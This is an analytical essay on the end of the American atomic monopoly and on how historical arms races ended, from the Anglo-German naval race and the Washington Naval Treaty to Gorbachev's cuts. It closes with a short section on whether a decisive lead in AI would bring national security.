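In June 1948 the Soviet Union closed the roads, railways and canals to the western sectors of Berlin, which lay deep inside its occupation zone. It wanted to prevent the Western powers from creating a West German state or, failing that, to force them out of the city. The Americans and British flew in food and coal for about two million people.

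In July Truman sent B-29s, the type of bomber that had attacked Hiroshima, to Europe. Holloway regards this as the most overt use of the bomb in American diplomacy during the crisis years of the late 1940s. But these B-29s lacked the modifications needed to carry atomic bombs.

That month James Forrestal, the secretary of defense, asked Truman to transfer the bombs from the civilian Atomic Energy Commission to the armed forces. Alex Wellerstein (2025), in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, reconstructs the meeting from the diary of the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal. Truman said the bomb "isn't a military weapon" because it killed women, children and unarmed people. He turned Forrestal down two days later. In September he tacitly approved NSC-30, a policy paper that told the services to plan for atomic war but left the president to decide whether to use the bomb. NSC-30 also warned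 against giving Moscow any reason to think the United States might hold back.

Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. In return, the Western powers ended their own restrictions on trade with the Soviet zone and agreed to another meeting of foreign ministers, which settled little. The Western powers stayed in Berlin, and West Germany was founded that month.

The end of the Berlin blockade was a clear success for the United States, but it owed more to the airlift than to the bomb. The bomb may help to explain why Soviet forces did not shoot down the transport aircraft. Ordinary fear of war could also explain it, since Truman's government decided against sending an armed convoy up the road to Berlin even though the Soviet Union had no atomic weapons.

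### Whether the bomb protected western Europe

The Soviet army did not attack western Europe during the monopoly. Churchill, then leader of the opposition in Britain, said in March 1949 that only the American bomb had prevented it. After hearing about the bomb tests of spring 1948, Truman told Lilienthal and his colleagues that there would be no question of another war if Stalin could see one of the explosions.

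In *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), the political scientist John Mueller argues that the great powers would have avoided another world war even without the bomb, because they remembered the last one, the United States could outproduce anyone in a long war, and the Soviet Union was fairly content with what it had gained.

American intelligence at the time partly supports Mueller. Donald Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, notes that CIA analysts repeatedly told the government that Soviet moves, however threatening, were unlikely to lead to an attack on the West. Later research has confirmed their judgment. The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people and much of its industry in the war, and needed years to recover. If Stalin did not want to attack, the American bomb did little to prevent an attack.

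The bomb may still have mattered, because it was part of American power, which was one of the things that made an attack unattractive. Holloway's view that the bomb encouraged restraint seems reasonable, but Churchill's claim that nothing else was holding Stalin back is harder to believe.

The bomb may have affected American behaviour more. Holloway thinks it gave the United States the confidence to promise to defend western Europe in the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949. Britain had refused to make France such a promise before 1914. The treaty outlasted the monopoly, which ended less than five months after it was signed.

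### The Baruch Plan

The United States also offered to give up its monopoly in exchange for international control of atomic energy. In March 1946 a group under Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, proposed a new United Nations authority in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. The authority would own the world's uranium mines and the plants that turned ore into bomb material, as AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* summarises. It would run its own reactors and laboratories, supply fuel to national power stations and inspect them.

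The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946. He added a rule that no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would destroy its bombs only after the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first and controls set up later. The United Nations commission approved the American plan at the end of the year, but the Soviet Union abstained and the plan was never carried out.

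Sophia Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews several explanations for the plan's failure. Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied the plan for lessons about powerful new technologies, point to Cold War tension, fears for national sovereignty, secrecy and domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues stress that the Soviet government saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

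Moscow had grounds for that suspicion. Under Baruch's timetable, it would have had to open its mines and laboratories while the United States still had bombs. Even after destroying those bombs, the Americans would have known how to build more. But the Soviet timetable would have required the United States to disarm before it could check what the Soviet Union was doing. The American lead made an agreement harder to reach because whichever side moved first would be exposed to the other.

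Stalin probably would not have accepted any deal that left him without a bomb. He had ordered a crash programme on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima and ten months before Baruch presented his plan. A more generous American offer might have tested this, but it probably would not have changed his mind.

### Proposals for preventive war

While it was ahead, the United States had a motive to attack the Soviet Union, because the Soviets could not credibly promise to be harmless once they had the bomb. The same commitment problem had worried German leaders in 1914.

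*Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) traces the case for preventive war through the reports and lectures of several American officers. General Orvil Anderson, the main author of an official report on the bombing of Japan, argued that an enemy committed an act of war by building a force meant to eventually destroy America, and that destroying that force first was therefore a form of defence.

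The board that evaluated the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini, in the Pacific, reported in December 1947 that the United States must be ready to strike before an enemy could do it serious damage. The Joint Chiefs marked the paragraphs on this point when they sent the report to Truman, and noted that the decision was political. In his covering letter, Forrestal wrote of making it the president's duty, after consulting the Cabinet, to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent an attack, which would mean striking first.

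Gentile calls all of this preventive war, but the board was mostly concerned with an enemy that was already preparing to attack. This is a narrower case than attacking a country because it will be stronger in a few years. Anderson's argument covers both cases.

The best-known public calls for preventive war came in August 1950, a year after the Soviet test. The navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said in Boston that the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". The government disowned the speech. Soon afterwards Anderson recommended preventive war in an interview, and the head of the air force removed him as commandant of the Air War College.

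Preventive war never became official policy. Gentile attributes this to the American ideal of never striking first and to uncertainty about what would justify an attack. Truman wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile warns that Truman was reading later ideas about deterrence back into the 1940s, when military planners thought mainly about how to win a war. The warning is fair about the planners, but Truman's private remarks at the time also show how much he disliked the bomb. Wellerstein argues that Truman was deeply hostile to nuclear weapons and associated them with murder.

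Truman also had practical reasons not to start a war. Moltke could offer the Kaiser a plan to beat France in six weeks, but the American Joint Chiefs had only a long war to propose, which would probably begin with the loss of western Europe. American intelligence services told them there was still plenty of time.

### How the monopoly ended early

In October 1946 the CIA's predecessor organisation estimated that the Soviet Union would produce a bomb between 1950 and 1953. The estimates became less accurate as the analysts did more work. By July 1948 the CIA gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. It repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

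Steury blames a general failure to piece the evidence together more than any single shortcoming. One error was to conclude from pre-war geological surveys that the Soviet Union did not have enough uranium. The best ore, containing 50 per cent uranium or more, was almost entirely in American or British hands, while Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2 per cent. But analysts did not know that by 1946 the Soviet Union was mining usable deposits in the Urals.

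The analysts had evidence that should have made them doubt the geological surveys. In January 1947, a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the works was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made only 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year. Calcium this pure was used to extract uranium metal, and 30 tons was enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium. The analysts trusted the surveys and decided that a programme of that size was impossible.

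They also assumed that Soviet scientists would need about as long as the Americans had. But those scientists had help from spies and captured German specialists, and they knew from Hiroshima that a bomb would work. Even so, the first Soviet test came twenty months later than the date their government had set in 1946.

Before 1914, naval attachés could count the battleships under construction, and Churchill could adjust his programme when Tirpitz ordered another. The United States could not observe Soviet laboratories in this way. It knew that its lead was temporary but misjudged how long it would last.

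### The hydrogen bomb, NSC-68 and Korea

In early September 1949, an American aircraft picked up radioactive debris from the first Soviet atomic test, and Truman announced the test on 23 September. On 31 January 1950 he announced that the United States would develop a hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic explosion to set off a much larger one.

The first full test of an American hydrogen bomb, in November 1952, yielded about 10 megatons, slightly more than the entire American stockpile of 1950. The Soviet Union tested an intermediate design in August 1953 and a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955. The second American lead therefore lasted three years, compared with four for the first.

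Truman also asked for a review of American strategy. The resulting paper, NSC-68, warned in April 1950 that the Soviet Union would be able to launch a surprise atomic attack within four or five years, and called for a rapid build-up of all the armed forces. The proposal looked too expensive until North Korea invaded South Korea in June. By 1953 the American defence budget was three times as large as in 1950.

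The dates do not fit very well with the idea that the end of the monopoly led to the Korean War. On 24 September 1949, nearly four weeks after the Soviet test, the Soviet leadership told Kim Il Sung, the North Korean leader, not to attack. Stalin changed his mind in January 1950. Holloway thinks the communist victory in China mattered more than the Soviet bomb, because China could now help Kim. The Soviet Union did not have enough plutonium for its second bomb until November 1949, or for its third until the end of December.

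The Soviet bomb may have mattered more when China considered entering the war that autumn. Chinese leaders who opposed entry feared an American atomic attack, while those in favour argued that the alliance with the Soviet Union would deter one. The American stockpile of about 300 bombs prevented neither the invasion nor China's entry.

Truman did not seriously consider using the bomb in Korea. The country offered few good targets, and enemy troops who spread out would have suffered little. Attacking bases or cities in China would have widened the war, which Washington wanted to avoid. America's European allies also strongly opposed using the bomb. When Truman seemed to suggest at a press conference that General Douglas MacArthur might decide whether to use it, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington for reassurance.

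### The case for using the lead early

By the mid-1950s both countries could make weapons hundreds of times more powerful than the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. During the monopoly, some had argued that this danger justified an early war, or at least the threat of one. George Quester's *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000) sets out their case in full. The argument was that a war in the late 1940s, with a few primitive bombs on one side only, would have been terrible but might have prevented a later war with hydrogen bombs on both sides.

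Kenneth Blackwell writes in *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, a review of Quester's book, that the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted to threaten Stalin with war before the Soviet Union had the bomb and was prepared to carry out the threat. Russell later called for accommodation with the communist world. Quester thinks the two positions may have been consistent, because a threat that made sense against a country without atomic weapons could be suicidal against one that had them.

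A milder argument, which does not involve war, is that the United States might have gained enough bargaining power to make the Soviet Union stop its bomb program if it had kept building bombs at full speed after 1945. An early race with a clear winner could then prevent a longer and more dangerous one. The production figures give this some support. The United States built only four bombs in 1947 but 123 in 1949, so it could probably have had a serious arsenal sooner with more effort.

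Even with more bombs, American officials would have needed to know where the Soviet atomic plants were and how close the Soviets were to building a bomb, and they badly misjudged the second. Stalin would also have had to believe the threat. He had responded stubbornly to the bomb's mere existence, and he could have answered an ultimatum by sending his army into western Europe, which the Americans did not expect to hold.

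If Stalin had given in anyway, inspectors would have had to work inside a hostile police state for decades, and the United States would have had to be ready to attack each time they found something or the Soviet government expelled them. If he had refused, the United States would have had to win the long war its planners foresaw and then occupy or at least supervise the Soviet Union. It would also have needed to keep other governments from building a bomb, including its ally Britain, which tested one in October 1952.

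Quester himself doubts that a preventive war would have solved the problem for good, and he argues that a liberal democracy could not have begun a war of mass destruction in cold blood. Russell and the others were right that the race would become far more dangerous, and the fact that it has not led to nuclear war does not prove that the risk was small. But their remedy required the United States to accept a catastrophe that was certain, or a serious risk of one, to avoid a larger one that might never happen.

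## How other arms races have ended

In *Arms Races* (1958), the political scientist Samuel Huntington listed thirteen arms races, including the naval race between Britain and Germany and the nuclear race between the United States and the Soviet Union. He counted a build-up as an arms race only if two states or coalitions were arming against each other in peacetime. The growth of the American navy in the 1880s did not qualify, because it had little to do with what any other country was building.

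Huntington thought an arms race could end in war, in a formal or informal agreement, or in victory for one side once its rival gave up. His essay does not give the outcome of each race. The Federation of American Scientists added the outcomes when it reprinted the essay in 1987, relying partly on the judgment of Charles Fairbanks of Johns Hopkins University.

| Rivals | Forces | Years | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|
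| Britain and France | Naval | 1840–1866 | Petered out |
| France and Germany | Land | 1874–1894 | Petered out |
| Britain against France and Russia | Naval | 1884–1904 | Petered out |
| Argentina and Chile | Naval | 1890–1902 | Agreement |
| Britain and Germany | Naval | 1898–1912 | Petered out |
| France and Germany | Land | 1911–1914 | War |
| Britain and the United States | Naval | 1916–1930 | Agreement |
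| Japan and the United States | Naval | 1916–1922 | Agreement |
| France and Germany | Land | 1934–1939 | War |
| Soviet Union and Germany | Land | 1934–1941 | War |
| Britain and Germany | Air | 1934–1939 | War |
| Japan and the United States | Naval | 1934–1941 | War |
| Soviet Union and the United States | Nuclear | From 1946 | Unfinished in 1987 |

Of the twelve finished races, five ended in war, three ended in agreement, and four petered out. In three of those four, one side conceded. Huntington writes that continental rivals challenged Britain at sea three times in a century, and that each time Britain outbuilt them until they gave up. The fourth, the Franco-German race of 1874–1894, had no clear winner. Tensions eased and both countries slowed their buildups.

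Huntington dates the end of the Anglo-German naval race to 1912 and counts it as a British victory, because Tirpitz accepted a ratio of sixteen to ten that year. He links the war of 1914 to the separate race between the French and German armies, which fits the evidence that battleships did not cause the war. But the 1912 date is debatable, since Tirpitz did not stop asking for more ships until 1914. If the naval race lasted until August 1914, two of the races on his list ended in concessions and six in war.

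Twelve cases are also too few to give reliable odds. Five of the twelve races, or 42 per cent, ended in war, but even if the cases were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 72 per cent. They were not independent, because all five of those races ended in one of the two world wars, and Nazi Germany took part in three of them. Britain also won all three races that ended in concession. The list shows that concession is a fairly common way for a race to end, but not how likely it is in a new race between different countries.

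### Why some races may be safer than others

Huntington thought war was most likely early in an arms race. When one state starts to build, its rival can build too or look for allies, but the rival may also attack while it is still ahead. If the rival waits and then hurries to catch up, the state that started the race may attack before it loses its new advantage. Huntington saw this danger in the late French and British response to German rearmament in the 1930s. If a race continues past this stage, each side gets used to the other's regular increases.

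The races on his list that ended in war lasted about five years on average, compared with eleven for those that ended in agreement and twenty for those that faded without either. These averages are weak evidence, because a war cuts a race short. Stronger evidence is that six of the twelve races lasted longer than seven years and none of those ended in war. But the Anglo-German race is one of the six, so this finding also depends on dating its end to 1912.

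He also thought that races in numbers were more dangerous than races to develop new weapons. In a race of numbers, the richer or more determined side usually gets ahead and stays there. Both sides have to spend more each year, and governments stir up hostility towards the rival to justify the taxes. Eventually war may seem no worse than continuing to pay. A new type of weapon gives the side that is behind a fresh start, so when innovation is rapid, he wrote, arms races are "always beginning, never ending". Much of the money for the new weapon can come from scrapping older ones. British naval spending fell from £35.5 million in 1903–04 to £32.2 million in 1908–09, even though Britain introduced the dreadnought in those years.

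France used new technology to catch up with Britain in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1852 Britain had 73 sailing ships of the line to France's 45. France concentrated on steam, and by 1858 each navy had 29 steam-powered ships of the line. Britain then pulled ahead again, with 53 to 35 in 1861. But by then France was building armoured ships, known as ironclads, and in May 1861 it had 15 built or under construction to Britain's 7. Britain had more coal, iron and industry, and by 1866 it had 19 ironclads to France's 13. France then stopped trying to catch up and went back to having a navy about two-thirds as strong as Britain's. Its inventions had delayed this by several years, but Britain could copy them.

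The Federation's 1987 commentary suggests another reason why races in numbers might end in war more often. A government that expects to fight soon needs weapons it can use now, while one that expects peace can wait for research. If so, buying large numbers of existing weapons is a sign that war is coming rather than a cause of it. The economists Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator reached the opposite conclusion from Huntington's, according to *Arms Races and the Onset of War* (Arlt, 2018), a bachelor's thesis that reviews formal models of arms races. In their model of a missile war, improving weapons is more dangerous than adding to their number, because a state needs a larger arsenal to deter a technologically advanced rival.

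According to the Federation's table, four of the six arms races purely in numbers ended in war, compared with one of the six that involved new types of weapon. But the table counts the American-Japanese race of 1934–1941 as purely in numbers, although aircraft carriers were changing naval warfare in those years. The table therefore cannot settle whether the type of race affects the chance of war.

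### What the statistics show

Sir Edward Grey concluded after the First World War that the growth of armaments had made the war inevitable. According to the encyclopedia entry *Arms Race*, this idea took hold because politicians and the public could not find an ordinary political explanation for such a long and terrible war. The peacemakers of 1919 made disarmament one of the League of Nations' aims, as History News Network notes.

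In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace tested the idea in *Arms Races and Escalation*. He examined 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965 and found that those that took place during an arms race were far more likely to lead to war. Critics objected that he had treated each pair of countries as a separate case, so the two world wars supplied most of his wars. Paul Diehl combined related disputes in *Arms Races and Escalation: A Closer Look* (1983). He also used a simpler definition of a race, in which both sides had increased military spending by at least 8 per cent a year for three years. The difference became much smaller:

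| | Disputes during an arms race that led to war | Other disputes that led to war |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82 per cent) | 3 of 71 (4 per cent) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23 per cent) | 9 of 73 (12 per cent) |

If arms races made no difference to the risk of war, Diehl would have expected about two wars among his thirteen races. He found three, and a difference that small could easily be chance.

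In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997), Susan Sample tried to resolve the disagreement by testing several definitions of an arms race on several lists of disputes. She found that disputes were generally more likely to lead to war during arms races, but her results did not support as stark a difference as Wallace's. Long-standing rivals are more likely than other countries both to race and to fight. Toby Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl accounted for this in *Just Part of the Game?* (2011) and found that an arms race raised the risk of war only in the later stages of a long rivalry.

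This does not necessarily contradict Huntington, because old rivals can begin a new race, as France and Germany did in 1911 after forty years as enemies.

The studies by Wallace and Diehl also have a selection problem, because they start with countries that were already in a dispute and so leave out any arms race that deterred countries from starting one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are twenty pairs of hostile states. Ten pairs arm, which prevents a dispute in seven of them. The other three have disputes, two of which lead to war. The ten pairs that do not arm all have disputes, four of which lead to war. Arming has cut the number of wars from four to two, but a study of disputes alone would find that it raised the risk of war from 40 to 67 per cent.

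The bias can also make arms races look more dangerous than they are, because governments arm when they expect to fight, so a quarrel can cause both the race and the war. Better statistics could partly correct for this, but there are few cases. Fearon (2011) notes in *Arming and Arms Races* that large studies usually find only twenty to thirty arms races involving major powers between 1816 and the end of the Cold War.

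### Why the poorer side may stop

In *Arms Races and Arms Control* (2000), Andrew Kydd argues that races start when two states have a conflict of interest and are unsure whether at least one of them can afford more weapons. The race then helps them find out.

Suppose a new squadron costs the poorer state 3. It is worth 10 if the richer state does not respond, but nothing if the richer state builds enough to restore the old balance. At first the poorer state thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of a response. The squadron's expected value is therefore 5, which is more than it costs, so the poorer state builds it. The richer state then raises taxes and restores the balance. The poorer state now puts the chance of a response to the next squadron at 80 per cent. That squadron's expected value is only 2, which is less than it costs, so the poorer state stops building.

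These numbers are invented, but Britain's 1909 budget was evidence of the same kind, because a government that could not afford a long race would have struggled to pass such a budget. Kydd argues that an arms race can even make war less likely, because it reduces uncertainty. He also concludes that arms control is hardest to achieve when the two sides in a dispute are unsure of each other's strength, which is also when it is most needed.

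The poorer side must also believe that it will be safe if it stops. In Fearon's model, two states repeatedly choose whether to build a unit of arms and then whether to attack. Weapons last, so they accumulate. In the simplest version, an attacker wins if it has at least *m* times as many weapons as the defender. Two equal states keep building until neither could win by secretly adding one more unit.

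If *m* is 1.5, the two states cannot stop at two units each, because one more unit would give the attacker a 3 to 2 advantage. At three units each, one more gives only 4 to 3, so both can stop. In general, they can stop at the smallest whole number greater than 1/(*m* − 1), which is two units if *m* is 2 and six if *m* is 1.2. They do not need a treaty to stop there, and neither side has lost.

Fearon also considers a satisfied state facing one that wants its territory. The satisfied state has a strong reason to arm, but its rival has no reason to pay for weapons it will not be able to use. In his five numerical examples, the satisfied state builds once and its rival gives up without building in 97 to 99 per cent of cases, and war breaks out in less than 2 per cent. But if both build in the first round, war becomes more likely. In one example, the chance of war before the next change in arms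 levels rises from 0.5 to 46 per cent. Huntington expected the opposite. However, Fearon's figures depend on values he chose for illustration, and he presents this part of his work as a draft.

A large gap in wealth does not always make it safe for the poorer state to concede the race. If one state in the model can build much faster than the other and wants its territory, it attacks at the start. The poorer state is safer if it has another means of defence or if its rival has little to gain from attacking it. Germany could fall behind at sea because its army still protected it from invasion, but its generals thought it too dangerous to fall behind on land.

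### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, Britain could not outbuild the United States, which had far more money and industrial capacity. In 1916 the United States had adopted a programme of ten battleships and six battlecruisers. Japan planned eight new battleships and eight battlecruisers, and by 1921 its navy was taking about a third of the government's budget.

In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by naming the ships that he wanted each country to give up. The United States would scrap 30, Britain 19 and Japan 17, counting ships that were still under construction or only planned. In February 1922 the three countries, along with France and Italy, signed a treaty that limited the total tonnage of their capital ships and aircraft carriers:

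| | Capital ships, tons | Aircraft carriers, tons |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The American, British and Japanese limits were in the ratio 5:5:3. With a few exceptions, the countries also agreed not to build capital ships for ten years, and they limited future ones to 35,000 tons each.

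The United States gave up the most ships, but its ability to build more was the main pressure on Britain and Japan. Britain had fought to keep a clear lead over Germany and now accepted equality with the United States. Congress might not have paid to finish the American building programme, because many members wanted to cut naval spending. But neither Britain nor Japan could count on that, and waiting to find out would have been very expensive.

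Japan had wanted a navy 70 per cent as strong as the American one. Its planners believed that a fleet attacking across the Pacific needed to be at least one and a half times as strong as the defender. At 70 per cent, the American fleet would have been 1.43 times as strong as Japan's, just below that threshold. Japan accepted 60 per cent, which put the American fleet above it, at 1.67 times. The navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, thought Japan could not afford to compete. He pointed out that Japan would have to borrow money to fight the United States, and that only the United States could lend it enough.

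In return, the United States promised not to build new fortifications or naval bases in the Philippines or Guam, and Britain made the same promise about Hong Kong. Hawaii and Singapore were exempt. Without a well-equipped base in the western Pacific, the American fleet would be much weaker by the time it reached Japan, so the promise partly made up for the lower ratio. Japan also kept the Mutsu, a new battleship that Hughes had wanted to scrap. Hughes knew he could hold out for 60 per cent because American codebreakers had read a telegram from Tokyo allowing the Japanese delegates to accept that figure if they obtained the limits on bases.

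Huntington thinks the treaty succeeded partly because it was narrow. It mainly limited battleships, which many people, especially in the United States, already considered out of date. It was also part of a wider settlement in East Asia, in which Britain ended its alliance with Japan and the powers made promises about China.

The competition then moved to cruisers. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit their number, so all the main navies began building ships of that size. A 1927 conference in Geneva failed because Britain and the United States could not agree on cruisers. They settled the dispute in the London Naval Treaty of 1930, which also extended the pause in building battleships. Japan accepted 60 per cent of American strength in heavy cruisers, 70 per cent in light cruisers and destroyers, and equality in submarines. Many Japanese naval officers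 thought this was too little. That November a nationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, who died of his wounds the following year.

In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, which expired at the end of 1936. Huntington points out that the 5:3 ratio had not changed since 1922. In his view, the treaty broke down because the people who took control in Japan would no longer accept an inferior navy.

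Japan began building two battleships of more than 60,000 tons each in 1937 and 1938. In July 1940, after the fall of France, Congress passed the Two-Ocean Navy Act, which authorised enlarging the American fleet by about 70 per cent. Japanese planners expected their navy to fall from roughly 70 per cent of American strength at the end of 1941 to 50 per cent in 1943 and 30 per cent in 1944. Japan was also running out of time because the United States had cut off its oil in the summer of 1941. Huntington regards the war Japan began at Pearl Harbor that December as partly preventive.

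Japan kept to its naval concession for as long as its government was willing to work with Britain and the United States. The settlement gave China no means of defending itself, and by 1937 Japan was trying to conquer the country. The United States cut off Japan's oil because of its expansion in China and Indochina, not the number of battleships it had built.

### The Soviet retreat

Mikhail Gorbachev became leader of the Soviet Union in March 1985. The country had roughly matched the United States in nuclear weapons and had more tanks in Europe, but its economy was much smaller. The CIA estimated that military spending took 15 to 17 per cent of Soviet output in the mid-1980s, compared with about 6 per cent in the United States. Some economists thought the Soviet figure was 25 per cent or more.

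Nobody knew the true burden of Soviet defence spending, because planners set prices and much of the spending was secret. The government published a defence budget of about 20 billion roubles for 1988. In May 1989 Gorbachev admitted that the current budget was 77.3 billion. The CIA had roughly doubled its own estimate in 1976, mainly because it had decided that Soviet arms factories were less efficient than it had thought, so the same weapons were costing the Soviet Union more than the Americans had realised.

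Gorbachev made some cuts by treaty and others on his own:

| Date | Measure | What it required |
|---|---|---|
| December 1987 | INF Treaty | The Soviet Union to destroy 1,846 missiles and the United States 846 |
| December 1988 | Gorbachev's speech to the United Nations | The Soviet Union to cut 500,000 troops, and 10,000 tanks in Europe, within two years |
| November 1990 | Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe | Each alliance to have no more than 20,000 tanks in Europe |
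| July 1991 | START Treaty | Each side to have no more than 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads, as the treaty counted them |

The INF Treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It allowed each country to inspect the other's missile sites, which the Soviet Union had long resisted. In his 1988 speech Gorbachev also promised, without asking for anything in return, to withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary.

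Fearon's model may explain why some of these cuts needed a treaty and others did not. Suppose that two states each have four units of arms, but three each would now be enough for safety because both have less desire to attack. If keeping weapons costs money, both would prefer three. But a state that cut alone would be at a disadvantage of 3 to 4, so the two might have to cut together. If both have far more than they need, either can make some cuts on its own. The Soviet army had enough tanks to give some up unilaterally, but Gorbachev wanted the American missiles in western Europe removed in return for giving up his own.

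Historians disagree about why Gorbachev retreated. Peter Schweizer, in *Victory* (1994), gives most of the credit to President Ronald Reagan's administration. He argues that it deliberately pressured the Soviet economy with higher American military spending, limits on technology exports and the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's 1983 plan to defend against nuclear missiles. Archie Brown, in *The Gorbachev Factor* (1996), attributes the change mainly to Gorbachev and his ideas. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth, in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000), argue that Soviet economic decline made retreat attractive to almost any leader.

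American pressure alone does not explain the timing of Gorbachev's concessions very well. The American build-up began around 1980, and the Soviets at first became more stubborn. In November 1983 Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks on intermediate-range missiles. Soviet military spending did not begin to fall until 1989. The three leaders before Gorbachev had faced many of the same economic problems without making comparable concessions.

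The Strategic Defense Initiative worried the Soviet government, but Gorbachev found that he did not have to match it. In February 1987 Jeremy Stone, the Federation's director, argued in the reprint of Huntington's essay that the Soviet Union could drop out of parts of the technological race because it would still have enough weapons to deter an attack. At the end of that month Gorbachev stopped making limits on the American programme a condition of a treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

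Gorbachev wanted to revive the civilian economy, and he could not easily do so while the armed forces took so much of the country's money, factories and scientists. The price of oil, a major Soviet export, also fell by about half in 1986. The economic burden gave any Soviet leader a strong reason to cut military spending, and American spending made it more expensive not to. But Gorbachev's own aims seem to explain why he went so far and did not use force to keep control of eastern Europe.

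### Why the Soviet retreat did not lead to war

The leaders of a declining power may be tempted to attack before it becomes weaker, as Moltke was in 1914. The Soviet Union declined much faster than Germany had expected to. It lost its allies in eastern Europe in 1989 and ceased to exist in December 1991, but its leaders never seriously considered attacking the United States to prevent this.

Nuclear weapons are an obvious reason the Soviet Union retreated rather than fought. No Soviet general could offer Gorbachev a plan for a nuclear war that would leave the country better off. The weapons also made retreat safer. Even under the START limits, the Soviet Union could have destroyed any country that invaded it, so Gorbachev could give up tanks, missiles and allies without fearing a NATO invasion.

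But nuclear weapons do not explain why the Soviet retreat was also peaceful within Europe. The Soviet Union already had nuclear weapons when it used force in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. It could have used force again in 1989, perhaps causing a crisis with the West. Gorbachev instead let the communist governments fall, and in 1990 he agreed that a united Germany could belong to NATO.

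Gorbachev gave up much of what the Soviet Union and the United States had been quarrelling over. Germany, by contrast, cut back on battleships before 1914 while preparing for a land war and supporting Austria-Hungary in the Balkans. The American government tried not to humiliate Gorbachev. President George H. W. Bush avoided celebrating when the Berlin Wall opened, and West Germany paid for Soviet troops to go home.

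These reasons all applied at once, so it is hard to tell which mattered most. A leader who wanted to keep eastern Europe by force might have brought the rivals closer to war, even with nuclear weapons on both sides. Parts of the settlement did not last. Russia attacked Ukraine, and in 2019 the United States left the INF Treaty after accusing Russia of breaking it.

### When a concession becomes a treaty

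Arms races often end with both a concession and an agreement. At Washington, Britain gave up its claim to a larger navy than the United States, and Japan gave up its hope of a navy 70 per cent the size of the American one. The INF Treaty required the Soviet Union to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States. The treaty on conventional forces in Europe set equal limits, but the Soviet side had to make much larger cuts to meet them. In each case, at least one government agreed to stop competing where it could no longer afford to.

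According to Huntington, the stronger side often proposes a treaty at this point because it wants its rival to accept its lead formally, so that it can spend less on keeping it. The weaker side may refuse because it does not want to make its inferiority permanent. Germany rejected Churchill's naval holidays, and the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan. Huntington expects the side that gives up more to ask for something else in return. Japan got the limits on Pacific bases, and Gorbachev got the removal of American missiles in western Europe that could reach Soviet territory within minutes.

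Some agreements are reached without a prior concession. Argentina and Chile both strained their finances by buying warships during a dispute over their border. In August 1901 the Chilean president told the American minister that his country must either use its weapons or reduce them. The next year the two governments agreed to limit their navies and to settle the remaining border questions by arbitration. Huntington concludes that high costs lead to a negotiated end when they fall about equally on both sides. A state that can easily afford to continue has less reason to bargain with a rival that is struggling to pay.

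A treaty may also cover a weapon that no longer matters much to the balance between two countries. In 1935 Germany agreed to limit its navy to 35 per cent of British strength, about half the share Tirpitz had wanted. Huntington thinks this was possible because Britain and Germany by then feared each other's aircraft more than each other's ships. Both kept building bombers and fighters, and Hitler renounced the naval agreement in April 1939, about four months before the war.

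## Whether a decisive lead in AI would bring security

After Britain and Germany agreed to limit their navies in 1935, they kept competing in the air. People who want the United States to win an AI race expect a lead so broad that the loser would have no other weapon to turn to. If they are right, the battleship race is a poor guide to what would follow.

A lead in AI could well help a country avoid defeat, as Britain's fleet did. There is much less reason to think it would keep the country out of a war, and trying to turn the lead into lasting dominance might start one.

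### Who makes the claim

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case for a decisive lead in AI in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He wrote that the military advantage from superintelligence might be comparable only with that from nuclear weapons, and that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't". He wanted the United States to compete hard for the lead and then use it to bring other countries into an international safety regime.

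Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, made a similar proposal that October in *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would "use AI to achieve robust military superiority" and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported the coalition. He hoped for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) quote both men and observe that such language gives China and Russia clear reason to worry about their own security. Amodei has since put more emphasis on restraint. In September 2026, his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for AI companies to coordinate the pace of progress and for global cooperation.

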